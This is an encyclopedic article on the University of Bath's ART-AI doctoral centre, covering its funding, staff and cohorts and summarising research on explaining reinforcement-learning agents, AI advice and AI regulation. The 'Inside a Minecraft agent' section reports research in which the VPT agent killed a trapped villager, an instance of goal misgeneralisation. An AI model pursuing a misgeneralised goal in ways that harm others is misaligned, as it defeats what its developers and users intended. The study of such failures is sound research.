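# ART-AI, the University of Bath's doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI

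## How the centre was founded, led and filled, 2019 to 2023

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) is a PhD programme at the University of Bath in the west of England. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most research grants in the country, paid for five yearly intakes, from 2019 to 2023. ART-AI belongs to Bath's computer science department but also admits engineers and social scientists, and all students spend a taught year together before they begin their theses. In January 2026, ART-AI's *Our Students* listed 61 people from the five intakes.

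### What a Centre for Doctoral Training is

In an ordinary British PhD, a student joins one supervisor, sometimes two, and starts on a thesis almost immediately. There is little compulsory teaching, funding usually lasts three to four years, and the department may not have admitted other students working on related topics. In a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT), a funder pays a university to recruit a group of PhD students (a cohort) on a single theme each year, teach them together and keep them in contact until they finish.

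The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, ran the competition that Bath won. In its call for full proposals, EPSRC (2018) asked for at least 50 students on a four-year doctorate, in five cohorts with ten or more expected in each. A centre needed about 20 to 40 experienced supervisors. It had to give students assessed coursework outside their own specialism and chances to learn from one another throughout the four years. At EPSRC's *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), a briefing for applicants, staff added that a bid had to show why its subject needed this format, since universities that simply wanted more PhD students could use other schemes.

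UKRI would pay fees, stipends and research allowances for the equivalent of at most 40 students, so even a centre of the minimum size had to cover a fifth of those costs from other sources, typically the university or outside partners.

The three adjectives in the centre's name overlap, and people in the field use them loosely. For example, a bank's machine-learning model might turn down loan applications. The system is transparent if applicants, auditors and regulators can inspect how it works and get an intelligible reason for a refusal. It is accountable if an identifiable person or firm has to answer for the refusal and correct it if it was wrong. Nobody can fine or dismiss a model, so in practice accountability falls on the people who build and deploy it. They act responsibly if they ask, before and during the work, whom the system might harm and whether to build it at all.

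ART-AI includes accountability in its research theme on transparency, which is about making AI systems "accessible, accountable, open to inspection and intelligible to diverse stakeholders". The closest thing to an official definition of "responsible" comes from the funder, EPSRC, which describes responsible innovation as a process for promoting science that is "socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest". EPSRC required every CDT to train students in responsible innovation, and warned at the briefing that it would reject any bid without such training, without sending it to reviewers. Every centre funded in that round therefore teaches some responsible innovation, but Bath's bid was unusual in making it the centre's subject.

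### The 2019 funding round

The AI competition opened in February 2018. According to UK Solar Physics' *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training to develop UK's skills in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice to researchers in that field, the background was the government's new industrial strategy and a review of the British AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. EPSRC ran the process for all seven research councils, which cover fields from medicine to the arts. Bids under one of the priorities, "Applications and Implications of Artificial Intelligence", did not have to contain a minimum share of engineering or physical science, which made room for a centre that wanted to teach social scientists and programmers together.

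EPSRC invited 37 AI bids to the second stage, with full proposals due by 31 July 2018. Outside reviewers commented on the proposals, and panels interviewed the applicants in November. Sixteen bids won funding. The University of Bath (2019) announced its success on 21 February 2019, the day the government published the list. UKRI put in £100 million across the 16 centres, universities added £23 million, and partners promised £78 million in cash or in kind. The plan was to train 1,000 students at 14 universities.

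The director, Eamonn O'Neill, wrote in ART-AI's annual report for 2019–20 that Bath's share was £6.9 million. The University of Bath's *Shaping the future of AI* gives the grant number as EP/S023437/1. In return for the funding, Bath agreed to recruit and train at least 60 students. If the national figures had been split evenly, each centre would have received £6.25 million and trained about 62 students, so ART-AI was typical in size and slightly better funded than average.

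Few other centres on UKRI's list are close to ART-AI in subject. Most concern a technique or a sector, such as natural language processing at Edinburgh, music at Queen Mary University of London and healthcare at Imperial College London. The closest is probably King's College London's centre in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence.

Sources differ on how long the scheme would run. Times Higher Education wrote of 1,000 students over five years, while UKRI gives eight years. Both can be right if the five years cover only admissions, since the last of five yearly intakes finishes a four-year course eight years after the first intake starts. EPSRC fixed every grant at 102 months and warned applicants that starting in April 2019 would leave "no wiggle room" at the end. ART-AI started that month, so on those original terms its grant runs out at the end of September 2027, when students admitted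 in 2023 finish their fourth year.

### Partners, staff and research themes

More than 30 partners supported the bid. The University of Bath highlighted the Financial Conduct Authority (the regulator of British financial firms), the Church of England, the engineering company Rolls-Royce, the engineering research organisation CFMS and a network of universities abroad. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI)*, an entry in a national directory of research centres, later listed partners including the Office for National Statistics, the National Physical Laboratory, Airbus, Thales, PwC, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research.

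A name on lists like these can mean anything from a funded studentship to a guest lecture, though EPSRC accepted letters of support only from organisations making a tangible contribution. In a few cases the contribution is on record. Civica, a software supplier to public bodies, offered internships of three to twelve months, according to BusinessCloud's *Digital solutions firm to train AI university students* (2019). An advertisement on the listings site FindAPhD was for a project with Rolls-Royce's defence business on AI in the design of safety-critical products. One of the project's research questions was how to produce evidence that would convince regulators the technology is safe. ART-AI's *Become a Partner* presents the arrangement to small firms as a cheap way to get research done when they have no staff for it, and to large firms as a way to try speculative ideas before investing in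 them.

O'Neill, a professor of computer science and head of the department, has directed the centre from the beginning. He studies how people interact with machines. Marina De Vos, the director of training, models rules and policies in formal logic so that a computer can check whether people or software agents have complied with them, and explain the answer. Brent Kiernan, the centre manager, had run an earlier CDT in digital entertainment at Bath.

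ART-AI's *Our Staff* lists six theme leads below them. Emma Carmel leads on AI and public policy and studies how governments use digital and algorithmic tools. Charles Larkin, an economist and former adviser in the Irish parliament, leads on the impact of AI on the economy and society. Özgür Şimşek leads on machine learning and works largely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions to take based on the rewards that follow them. Julian Padget, who works on systems of interacting software agents, leads on innovations in AI technologies. Ben Metcalfe, a biomedical engineer who builds interfaces to the nervous system, leads on autonomous systems and robotics. Alan Hunter, a specialist in underwater sonar, leads on partnerships and international relations. The staff list also has about 50 supervisors, more than EPSRC asked for, from departments including psychology, management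 and politics.

These titles do not line up with the centre's six research themes, which ART-AI gives as:

- transparency and intelligibility
- risk and decision making with AI
- safety and trust in human-machine systems
- policy-making with and for AI
- innovation in data-driven and "classical" AI (the older, rule-based kind)
- engineering applications of AI

Almost any AI thesis could fit one of the themes. ART-AI ties the fifth theme to "explainable and auditable support for human work", but the sixth covers any use of AI on a real engineering problem, and its description does not mention accountability.

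Joanna Bryson, the best-known person at the centre when it began, left almost immediately. She was a researcher in AI ethics and policy who had founded and led Bath's AI research group, according to *Professor Joanna J Bryson*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI. ART-AI's *Dr Joanna Bryson talks about the work of the new Centre* introduces her as the centre's lead for outreach and public engagement, and describes her as both a reader at Bath and a professor at the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin.

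Bryson was on Bath's faculty from 2002 to 2019, according to the Hertie School (2020). Her *Hertie Bio, December 2019 (800 characters)* (Bryson, 2019), which she evidently updated later, gives 1 February 2020 as the date she took up the Berlin chair. Four days earlier, on 28 January, she was due to give the main talk at the centre's official launch. The programme (ART-AI, 2020) lists both her affiliations and gives the three adjectives in the centre's name as the title of her talk. She had moved to Berlin before the first students were halfway through their first year.

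An independent advisory board monitors the centre's performance and meets every six months. Its first chair was Clive Hollick, a Labour peer and former media executive who had sat on the House of Lords committee on AI in 2017–18. He stepped down, apparently in 2021, when he became chair of the Lords committee on industry and regulators. ART-AI's *We Welcome the New Chair of Our Independent Advisory Board* names Husna Siddiqi, an information security specialist at the accountancy network KPMG, as his successor. The board's members at that point included people from the Foreign Office, the European Commission, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, a patent law practice and the trade association techUK.

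ART-AI described the board at the time as independent of both the university and the centre's partners. The present board is a little less independent of the university, because one member, Malcolm Brown, also teaches ethics to Bath's postgraduate AI students as a visiting lecturer. Brown is an ethicist who worked for the Church of England until January 2025.

### The four-year programme

Students first take a one-year Master of Research degree (MRes), then spend three years on a thesis. The MRes draws on three broad fields: AI and computer science, engineering and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each student takes specialist courses in one of these, their "home discipline", and introductory courses in the other two. O'Neill calls the intended result "specialists with perspectives". A sociologist, for example, takes advanced courses in social science and introductory ones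 in computing and engineering.

ART-AI lists four compulsory units: "Humans and intelligent machines", "AI challenge", "Interdisciplinary research preparation" and an "Interdisciplinary thesis formulation report". The last two prepare students for the thesis, so they do much of the planning for it during the taught year. Optional units range from mathematics for AI, machine learning and robotics software to the principles of social research and a course on AI as a social and political practice. Students are assessed by coursework and by written and oral examinations, and need 60% overall to enter the research phase. UKRI's *Centres for Doctoral Training*, which sets out the terms of these grants, requires a centre to apply the same progression rule to all its students.

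Companies and public bodies take part in the programme at two points. Once a year, on AI Challenge Day, guests from industry bring problems to work through with students. ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2026* (2026) describes small groups, each at a table with a host, reporting back to the whole room at the end. Later, students can do placements with outside organisations, which the centre encourages but does not require. In the questions and answers published with its 2022 recruitment webinar, ART-AI (2022) said most students go for up to six months at a time, usually in their second or third year.

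The same page shows that the centre had loosened its entry terms. An early advertisement, in NYU ITP's *Funded PhDs at New Center for Accountable, Responsible, and Transparent AI*, invited graduates from the UK and the EU and offered others funding only "in exceptional circumstances". By 2022 the centre's scholarships covered the full fee for both home and international students. Applicants had to submit a research proposal, even for a project the centre had already advertised, but they did not have to follow it afterwards.

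### Five cohorts

ILLC's *Multiple PhD Positions in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, University of Bath* (2019), a notice from Amsterdam's logic institute, advertised at least ten funded places a year. The application deadline was 1 April 2019, less than six weeks after the funding became public. The first students arrived that September.

ART-AI's student list, as of January 2026, has 10 names for 2019, 14 for 2020, 16 for 2021, 8 for 2022 and 13 for 2023. The 2021–22 annual report gives nine students for the first cohort, one fewer than the list, and the 2020–21 report gives 18 starters for September 2021, two more. In the 2020–21 report, ART-AI called those 18 its largest cohort so far, chosen from over 250 applications, or around 14 for each place.

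Students leaving could explain the two missing in 2021, but not why the first cohort is larger on the later count. A student returning from a break might explain that. Using the annual reports' figures in place of the list's gives a total of 62 instead of 61, so ART-AI met its target of 60 on either count. The eight names for 2022 are fewer than the ten students EPSRC expected in every cohort. UKRI's money covered the equivalent of 40 students, so the university, partners or other outside sources must have paid for about 21 of the 61, roughly a third.

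The scheme was built around bringing students together in person, but the pandemic forced the centre to move all its teaching and events online in March 2020, about six months after the first cohort arrived in Bath. The second cohort arrived that September with restrictions still in force, and the centre held no in-person events until the summer of 2021, when it ran a few. For the third cohort, it planned a welcome week ending with paddleboarding on the River Avon and a drink at a pub (ART-AI, 2021). O'Neill did not expect a full return to campus until October 2022, when the first cohort was entering its final year.

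Some of the changes were useful. Online and hybrid seminars brought in speakers and audiences from abroad, and the centre kept running them. Placements also continued, and six of the nine students ART-AI counted in its first cohort had been on one by 2022. These facts all come from the director's opening remarks in the annual reports. The reports are meant to be upbeat, so although the remarks are good evidence of what the centre did, they are much weaker evidence of how the students fared.

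EPSRC planned to review each centre once, after its third cohort had started, and reserved the right to restrict payments for new students afterwards. ART-AI's funding continued through the 2023 intake, which ART-AI described in its 2022–23 report as the last of the five that UKRI funded. Smaller cohorts followed in 2024 and 2025 without that funding.

The topics the 61 students chose give some idea of how far the centre's name describes its research. The table sorts their thesis titles into three groups. A title counts under explainability (how far people can get correct and usable reasons for what an AI system does) if it contains a form of "explain", "interpret" or "transparent". Any other title counts under governance and society if its subject is the rules, fairness, values or social effects of AI, or how people make decisions alongside it. The rest count as applied or general machine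 learning.

| Intake | Students listed | Explainability | Governance and society | Applied or general machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2020 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 2022 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 61 | 9 | 12 | 40 |

About two thirds of the titles, then, could have come from any AI department. At least a dozen of the 40 are medical or neurological, on subjects such as prosthetic arms, sleep and decoding speech from brain signals. Others deal with unexploded bombs on the seabed, chemical reactions or facial animation. A few projects in the last column could arguably go elsewhere, including a malaria screening tool that its author calls "ethically-aligned", one on "accountable and responsible" logistics, and one on using AI to find and support victims of sexual exploitation. Moving these three would make the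 split 9, 15 and 37.

A title is weak evidence of what a thesis covers, and one on collision avoidance for delivery drones may well include a chapter on who is responsible for a crash. Still, the balance resembles that of the theme leads, two of whom are social scientists and four technical. Reinforcement learning, Şimşek's field, is the technical interest that stands out across the columns. The term appears in 13 of the 61 titles, about one in five, including three of the nine on explainability.

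## Research on explaining what AI systems do

Before ART-AI existed, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson were already working at Bath to make robots' decisions visible to the people around them. Their work included *Robot transparency*, a paper on improving designers' and users' understanding of intelligent behaviour. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) cites it. At ART-AI itself, Dan Beechey has done the most sustained work on explanation, working with Özgür Şimşek on reinforcement learning.

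### Dividing credit among inputs

Beechey joined the centre in 2021, according to ART-AI, and his papers acknowledge its funding. The agents he studies observe a state made up of features such as position and speed, choose an action, receive a reward and move to a new state. An agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and its expected return is the total reward it will collect on average from a given state onwards. When the policy is a neural network, people can see what the agent did but not which features the choice depended on.

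Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, approached this with an old idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced his values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. Here the inputs are the group. Write $F$ for the full set of inputs and $v(C)$ for the result when the agent knows only the inputs in a subset $C$. The credit for input $i$ is

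$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what input $i$ adds to the inputs already in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what an input adds, over every order in which the agent could learn its inputs.

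A hypothetical agent has two inputs, A and B. Its expected return is 2 with neither input, 6 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| B first, then A | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The credits of 5 and 3 add up to 8, the whole gain from 2 to 10. A alone would add 4 and B alone would add 2, for a total of 6. The remaining 2 appears when the agent has both, and the formula splits it equally between them.

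Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total gain. Inputs that always add the same amount must get the same credit, and an input that never adds anything must get none. Finally, the credits for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of the credits for each game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 seats in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2. Any two of them can pass a law, so each gets one third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

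### Which result to divide up

The formula works for any $v$, so the explanation depends almost entirely on the choice of result. Earlier researchers had usually run SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on either the agent's policy or its value function, which predicts the agent's return. Beechey and colleagues use very small games to explain why neither approach shows users what information the agent needs to do well.

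In one game, an agent crosses a grid where going north is always the best move. It earns 8 from the row further from the goal and 9 from the nearer row. Without knowing the agent's position, someone would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the further row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. The coordinate helps predict the score, but the agent doesn't need it, because it would go north and earn 8 whether it knew its row or not.

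Noughts and crosses has the opposite problem. An agent playing perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and no square gets any credit, not even those holding the opponent's two marks that the agent has to block to avoid losing.

Scoring the policy is less misleading, but it shows only what influences the choice of action. Suppose a driverless car comes to a junction where left and right are equally short, and turns left because of a road sign. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the journey, so a user who thought it was important for good driving would be wrong.

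The researchers addressed this by calculating the return the agent would actually receive if it had to act without a given input. In the 2025 paper, they keep all three kinds of explanation and insist on labelling them by what they explain: behaviour (why the agent took this action), outcomes (what each input contributes to the return the agent actually receives) and predictions (what each input contributes to an estimate of that return).

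A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how these can differ. The hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it narrows down the codes. Its credit for the prediction is negative, because a clue of zero would have left only BB, which would have given a better expected return.

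### How to take an input away

All of this requires knowing how the agent would act without a given input, and a policy trained on complete states does not provide that information. Researchers could retrain the agent for every subset of inputs, but a retrained agent may behave quite differently from the one they want to explain.

Beechey and colleagues instead average the agent's action probabilities over all states in which the known inputs have their current values, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it. They prove that this averaged policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the known inputs. To explain outcomes, they have the agent follow the averaged policy in the state under study and its normal policy everywhere else.

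SHAP fills in missing inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. This can produce situations that never occur, such as a noughts-and-crosses board full of crosses, for which the agent has no meaningful response. One advantage of SHAP over the Bath method is that it guarantees zero credit for any input the policy never uses.

The 2025 paper gives an example, though it draws a milder conclusion from it. A car meets two road signs, one with a right arrow and "10 miles", the other with a left arrow and "2 miles". Suppose the car follows the arrows, ignores the distances and turns at random if it cannot see an arrow. Then the arrow should get all 0.5 of the credit for the right turn. Averaging over the states the car visits gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, because the distance alone identifies which sign the car has reached.

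The scores measure how much information an input carries about a decision, whether or not the system used that input. This may satisfy an engineer but might not satisfy a rejected loan applicant. If her postcode largely reveals her ethnicity, both could receive credit for the decision, and she could not tell which one the model had used. The authors acknowledge the problem, calling it "of paramount importance" that users understand the assumptions behind the values.

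### What exact calculation costs

The largest game in the 2023 paper is Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two mines, which has 16 inputs and about 175,000 states. In both positions analysed in the paper, the same square gets far more credit for performance than any other. It is the only square whose number determines where the second mine is, whereas several squares reveal the first. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the method can find something a person would not see at a glance.

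It is also close to the limit of what can be calculated exactly. One explanation with $n$ inputs requires an average over the states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of inputs, so the work grows as $2^n$ times the number of states. For this board that is 65,536 × 175,000, or more than 11 billion terms.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces the Shapley calculation with two neural networks. The first learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some inputs blanked out. Different states can look identical once inputs are missing, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over those states, which is the quantity the Shapley formula needs. The second network learns to assign credits to the inputs so that the credits in any subset add up as nearly as possible to what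 that subset changes. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally across the inputs. Once trained, FastSVERL can explain a state in a single pass.

The researchers checked accuracy on a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the right answers. Mean squared errors fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would mean a typical miss of 0.1, which is noticeable on a probability. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate. In another test, the amount of training needed depended mainly on the number of states and hardly at all on the number of inputs.

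They then moved to versions of Mastermind with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Each network needed about 0.7 to 1.3 million training updates, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can compute the true values at that size, so the second network's low training error shows only that it agrees with the first. In one sample position the credits looked sensible, with high scores for guesses that pinned down the code and roughly zero for a redundant guess and the empty rows. The paper also describes a shortcut that replaces the first network with random samples and roughly halves the training time. The authors present this result as preliminary.

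### Whether a fair attribution helps anyone

The 2023 paper also discusses a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, and gives reasons why one of the taxi's coordinates matters more than the other. Two years later, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They maintain that the original discussion was "not entirely incorrect", but concede that it considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over. If the method's designers can find a plausible explanation for numbers that are the wrong way round, other users presumably will too.

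The main objection to this approach is that the four conditions guarantee only that credit is shared out consistently, not that someone who sees the result will understand the agent better, predict what it does next or have grounds to contest a decision. To contest a refusal, a person usually needs to know what rule the system applied or what would have changed the answer, and a list of credits contains neither. The researchers accept much of this. They write that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and Beechey and Şimşek call user studies "essential", though none of the three papers includes one.

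Other researchers have since extended the method. *BXRL* (2026) points out that crediting inputs for expected return can give zero to an input that strongly affects how the environment works but makes no difference to good decisions. It proposes instead dividing up a measure of any behaviour a user cares about. *ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to agents with many inputs and actions, and its evaluation includes a study of people's comprehension and trust, based on structured feedback.

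Such feedback needs care, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Byrne describes how people believe they understand a system well until they have to explain it. Trust is also an unreliable measure, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports two experiments in which making a robot's behaviour more or less transparent affected how much people trusted and accepted it.

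*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) casts the most doubt on feature credits, such as Shapley values. In the study, explanations that showed people similar examples supported their decisions better than explanations that scored features. Yet 11 participants preferred feature scores and 10 preferred examples, and some found the examples more tiring. The study was small and tested AI predictions rather than reinforcement learning agents, so it does not show that Beechey's explanations would fail. It does suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them.

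That matters for a newer ART-AI project by Xuying Zhong, who entered in 2023 and is studying which explanations people prefer. Zhong's supervisors are Şimşek and the psychologist Janina Hoffmann. According to ART-AI's *Xuying Zhong*, Zhong hypothesises that people will judge better how far to trust an AI system if its explanations match their preferences. The planned experiments would have to measure preference and good judgement separately, since the two did not go together in the 2023 study. They may also need to cover several kinds of decision, because Ahn et al. (2025) attribute the inconsistent results of earlier studies to too little attention to the individual user and the context.

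### Taking advice from AI

Joshua Tenn, another member of the 2021 cohort, studied how people use an algorithm's advice, rather than explanations of it. Hoffmann was one of his supervisors, and Civica, a public-sector software supplier, funded the PhD. According to ART-AI's page *Joshua Tenn*, he originally aimed to make people more open to AI advice because they overrate their own expertise. His thesis, *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques*, for which Bath awarded the PhD in July 2026, gave equal weight to the opposite mistake of following an algorithm when it is wrong.

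Calibration here means relying on the advice more when the algorithm is more accurate than the person and less when it is less accurate. Tenn distinguishes calibration across all decisions (macro-level) from calibration case by case (micro-level). For example, a doctor would have good macro-level but poor micro-level calibration if she followed a diagnostic system about as often as its record justifies, but accepted its errors and overruled it when it was right.

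Two experiments showed that the two levels can be measured separately and that participants can, to some extent, calibrate case by case. Three kinds of feedback improved neither their calibration nor their performance. Tenn then simulated various rules for weighing advice. Most would have helped, and rules close to case-by-case calibration did best. When he gave such rules to participants as guidance, two of the rules improved micro-level calibration, but participants' decisions were no more accurate overall.

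Tenn's participants had direct guidance on how much weight to give the advice, but it did not improve their performance. An explanation of how the system works is less direct help, so it would be surprising if it did better without a lot of careful design.

Other research supports his starting point. Research described in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) found that people make less use of good advice than they could. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, note that people both ignore accurate advice and trust inaccurate advice, and find that combining independent human and AI judgements gives more accurate decisions. That would avoid the need to persuade people to weigh advice well, at least where an organisation can collect the judgements separately.

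### Recognising unfamiliar images

Joe Goodier, from the 2020 cohort, worked on detecting images unlike those a model was trained on. This is one way to give people who rely on a system case by case the warning they need about cases it is likely to get wrong.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) uses diffusion models to detect images unlike those the model was trained on. These models learn to predict and remove noise that researchers have added to images. A model should do worse on kinds of images it was not trained on, so its error should show how unfamiliar an image is. But when there is little noise, a simple image is easy to clean up even if the model has never seen anything like it. Goodier and Campbell correct for this by comparing the error at low noise levels, where simplicity matters most, with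 the error across all levels.

They trained one model on pictures of clothing and tested it on 1,000 new clothing pictures and 1,000 handwritten digits. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction raised AUROC from 0.784 to between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on where they set the limit for low noise. The gain was smaller when the familiar images were colour photographs of animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. AUROC then rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964, again depending on the limit.

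ART-AI says Goodier's wider research is about detecting abnormal medical images and showing which features make them abnormal. His listed thesis topic is malaria microscopy. Telling a picture of a shirt from a handwritten seven is much easier than spotting an unusual blood sample, so the 2023 scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a clinic.

### Inside a Minecraft agent

Karolis Jucys, who joined the centre in 2022, studied what happens when an agent meets an unfamiliar situation and carries on regardless. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), written with Şimşek and researchers mainly from Montreal, examines VPT, an openly available agent that plays the building game Minecraft. VPT has 250 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of human play, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe.

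That task takes the agent three to ten minutes, but the agent can directly access only the last 128 frames, about six seconds. To see how it keeps track, the researchers plotted its attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly each earlier frame affects the current step. The weights were concentrated on the last three or four frames and a few older ones, such as the moment when a block broke. The researchers suggest that the older frames mark how far the agent has got, but call this speculative.

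Their most striking finding was that VPT would kill a villager. They stood a brown-clothed villager under some leaves, where a tree trunk would normally be, and fenced it in with invisible blocks so it could not run away. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched it to death, which takes about 20 blows. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a situation its training did not cover. The idea for the test came mostly from the general knowledge that vision models rely on superficial cues, rather than from the attention plots.

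They also switched off the attention layers' 8,192 outputs one at a time for each frame of a 15-second recording. This changed the agent's choices only when it was already uncertain. While it was punching the villager, it was almost completely certain, and switching off any single output made no difference.

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab "with a single rat", since a retrained copy of the same agent might behave differently. Another Minecraft agent, Steve-1, was easily induced to chop up village houses, so the problem may not be unique to VPT. The researchers tried one simple repair, blocking any attack unless the agent gave it a probability of at least 99%. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

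## Research on governing AI and on building values into it

Even a good explanation of a decision doesn't settle who is accountable for it or what rules it should have followed. At ART-AI, Catriona Gray and Deborah Morgan approached these questions by studying the institutions that buy and regulate AI. Jack McKinlay tried to write values into the software. His supervisors included Marina De Vos, who specialises in rules that computers can check.

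### AI in government

Gray joined ART-AI in 2019 with degrees in law, sociology and forced migration studies. In *Why I study the adoption of AI*, she notes that governments already use AI to detect fraud, assess risk in social care and predict crime. Her main worry is accountability, because many of these systems are complex, opaque and largely automatic.

Suppose a council buys software that ranks families by how urgently a social worker should visit, and it ranks a family near the bottom even though a child there is in danger. The social worker followed the ranking, the manager bought a product other councils used, and the supplier blames the council's records. A list of the factors behind the score would not settle which of the three should have caught the mistake. Somebody has to decide that before the council starts using the system, which is a good reason to study how governments adopt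 AI as well as how the systems work.

Gray's thesis, *Knowledge, value and risk in AI governance*, is a series of publications. According to ART-AI's *Catriona Gray*, it examines the adoption and regulation of "data-dependent" AI in a range of institutions. Her supervisors were De Vos and Emma Carmel. Carmel treats governance as a practice, which includes what officials, suppliers and others do from day to day as well as what the law requires of them. Gray's attention to adoption fits that approach, since a study of legislation alone would miss most of this daily work.

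Much of her work also draws on critical realism. Critical realists hold that social structures have real effects whether or not anyone notices them, and that people's accounts of those structures can be wrong. A critical realist studying a fraud-detection system would start by counting how often it flags migrants and then look for what produces the pattern, perhaps a data-sharing agreement that covers only migrants' records. But several causes can fit the same pattern, and one or two cases are often too few to tell them apart.

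E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists an article by Gray, *Between Knowledge and Value*, whose title also describes AI as a technology of dispossession. Dispossession ordinarily means taking something away from someone, but people whose data a company copies still have the data. The description is more convincing if they lose control over how the data is used, for example whether details they gave an aid agency can later be used against them at a border. A researcher could check that by finding out who can reuse the records and whether anyone could have refused.

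### Regulatory sandboxes

Morgan, a former corporate projects lawyer who joined in 2020, chose to study one regulatory tool, the sandbox, in which a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with an exemption from rules that would normally apply. Sandboxes matured in finance, as Plato-Shinar and Godwin explain in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, and governments have since adopted them for AI.

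A lender might, for instance, test an automated loan system on 500 customers while the regulator reviews the refusals. The lender finds out early whether its system is legal, and the regulator learns how the technology works before writing rules for it. But if the regulator has waived some rules, those 500 customers have less legal protection than everyone else.

According to ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan*, the project compares sandbox schemes to isolate which parts of their design have an effect, taking into account the regulatory system around each one. Morgan is interested in whether sandboxes help regulators anticipate risks and build their own expertise, so the number of products that reach the market would be a poor measure of success for her purposes.

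This question is sensible but hard to answer by comparing schemes, because there are few of them and they differ in many ways at once. Firms that apply to a sandbox are also likely to be better prepared than those that don't, so their later success may have little to do with the scheme. ART-AI's summary describes a plan but doesn't name the schemes or give results. Morgan's *Anticipatory regulatory instruments for AI systems* (2023) takes up only two pages of the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, so it can hardly be more than an outline.

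Since then, governments have gone ahead anyway. In 2025 the British government announced plans for sandboxes called the AI Growth Lab. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*, calls this an inverted use of sandboxes, which usually loosen the rules in heavily regulated industries. In Britain, companies are uncertain because there are so few rules on AI. Bird & Bird suggests that the government may want to find out what is holding back deployment and use that to design AI regulation later. This resembles the learning that interests Morgan, although Bird & Bird also sees the plan as shifting emphasis from safety to growth.

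The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires every member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that this will be easy, because member states have to build the capacity to run sandboxes, coordinate with one another and make the sandboxes attractive enough for firms to apply.

The last of these may be the hardest. Ahern points out that firms may worry about confidentiality, that the sandbox cannot relax legal rules during the test, and that a firm which completes it gets no presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, authorities treat a product as meeting the law unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Firms can get it by following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to accompany a law. A firm that mainly wants legal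 certainty might therefore skip the sandbox and wait for the standard.

### Writing the standards

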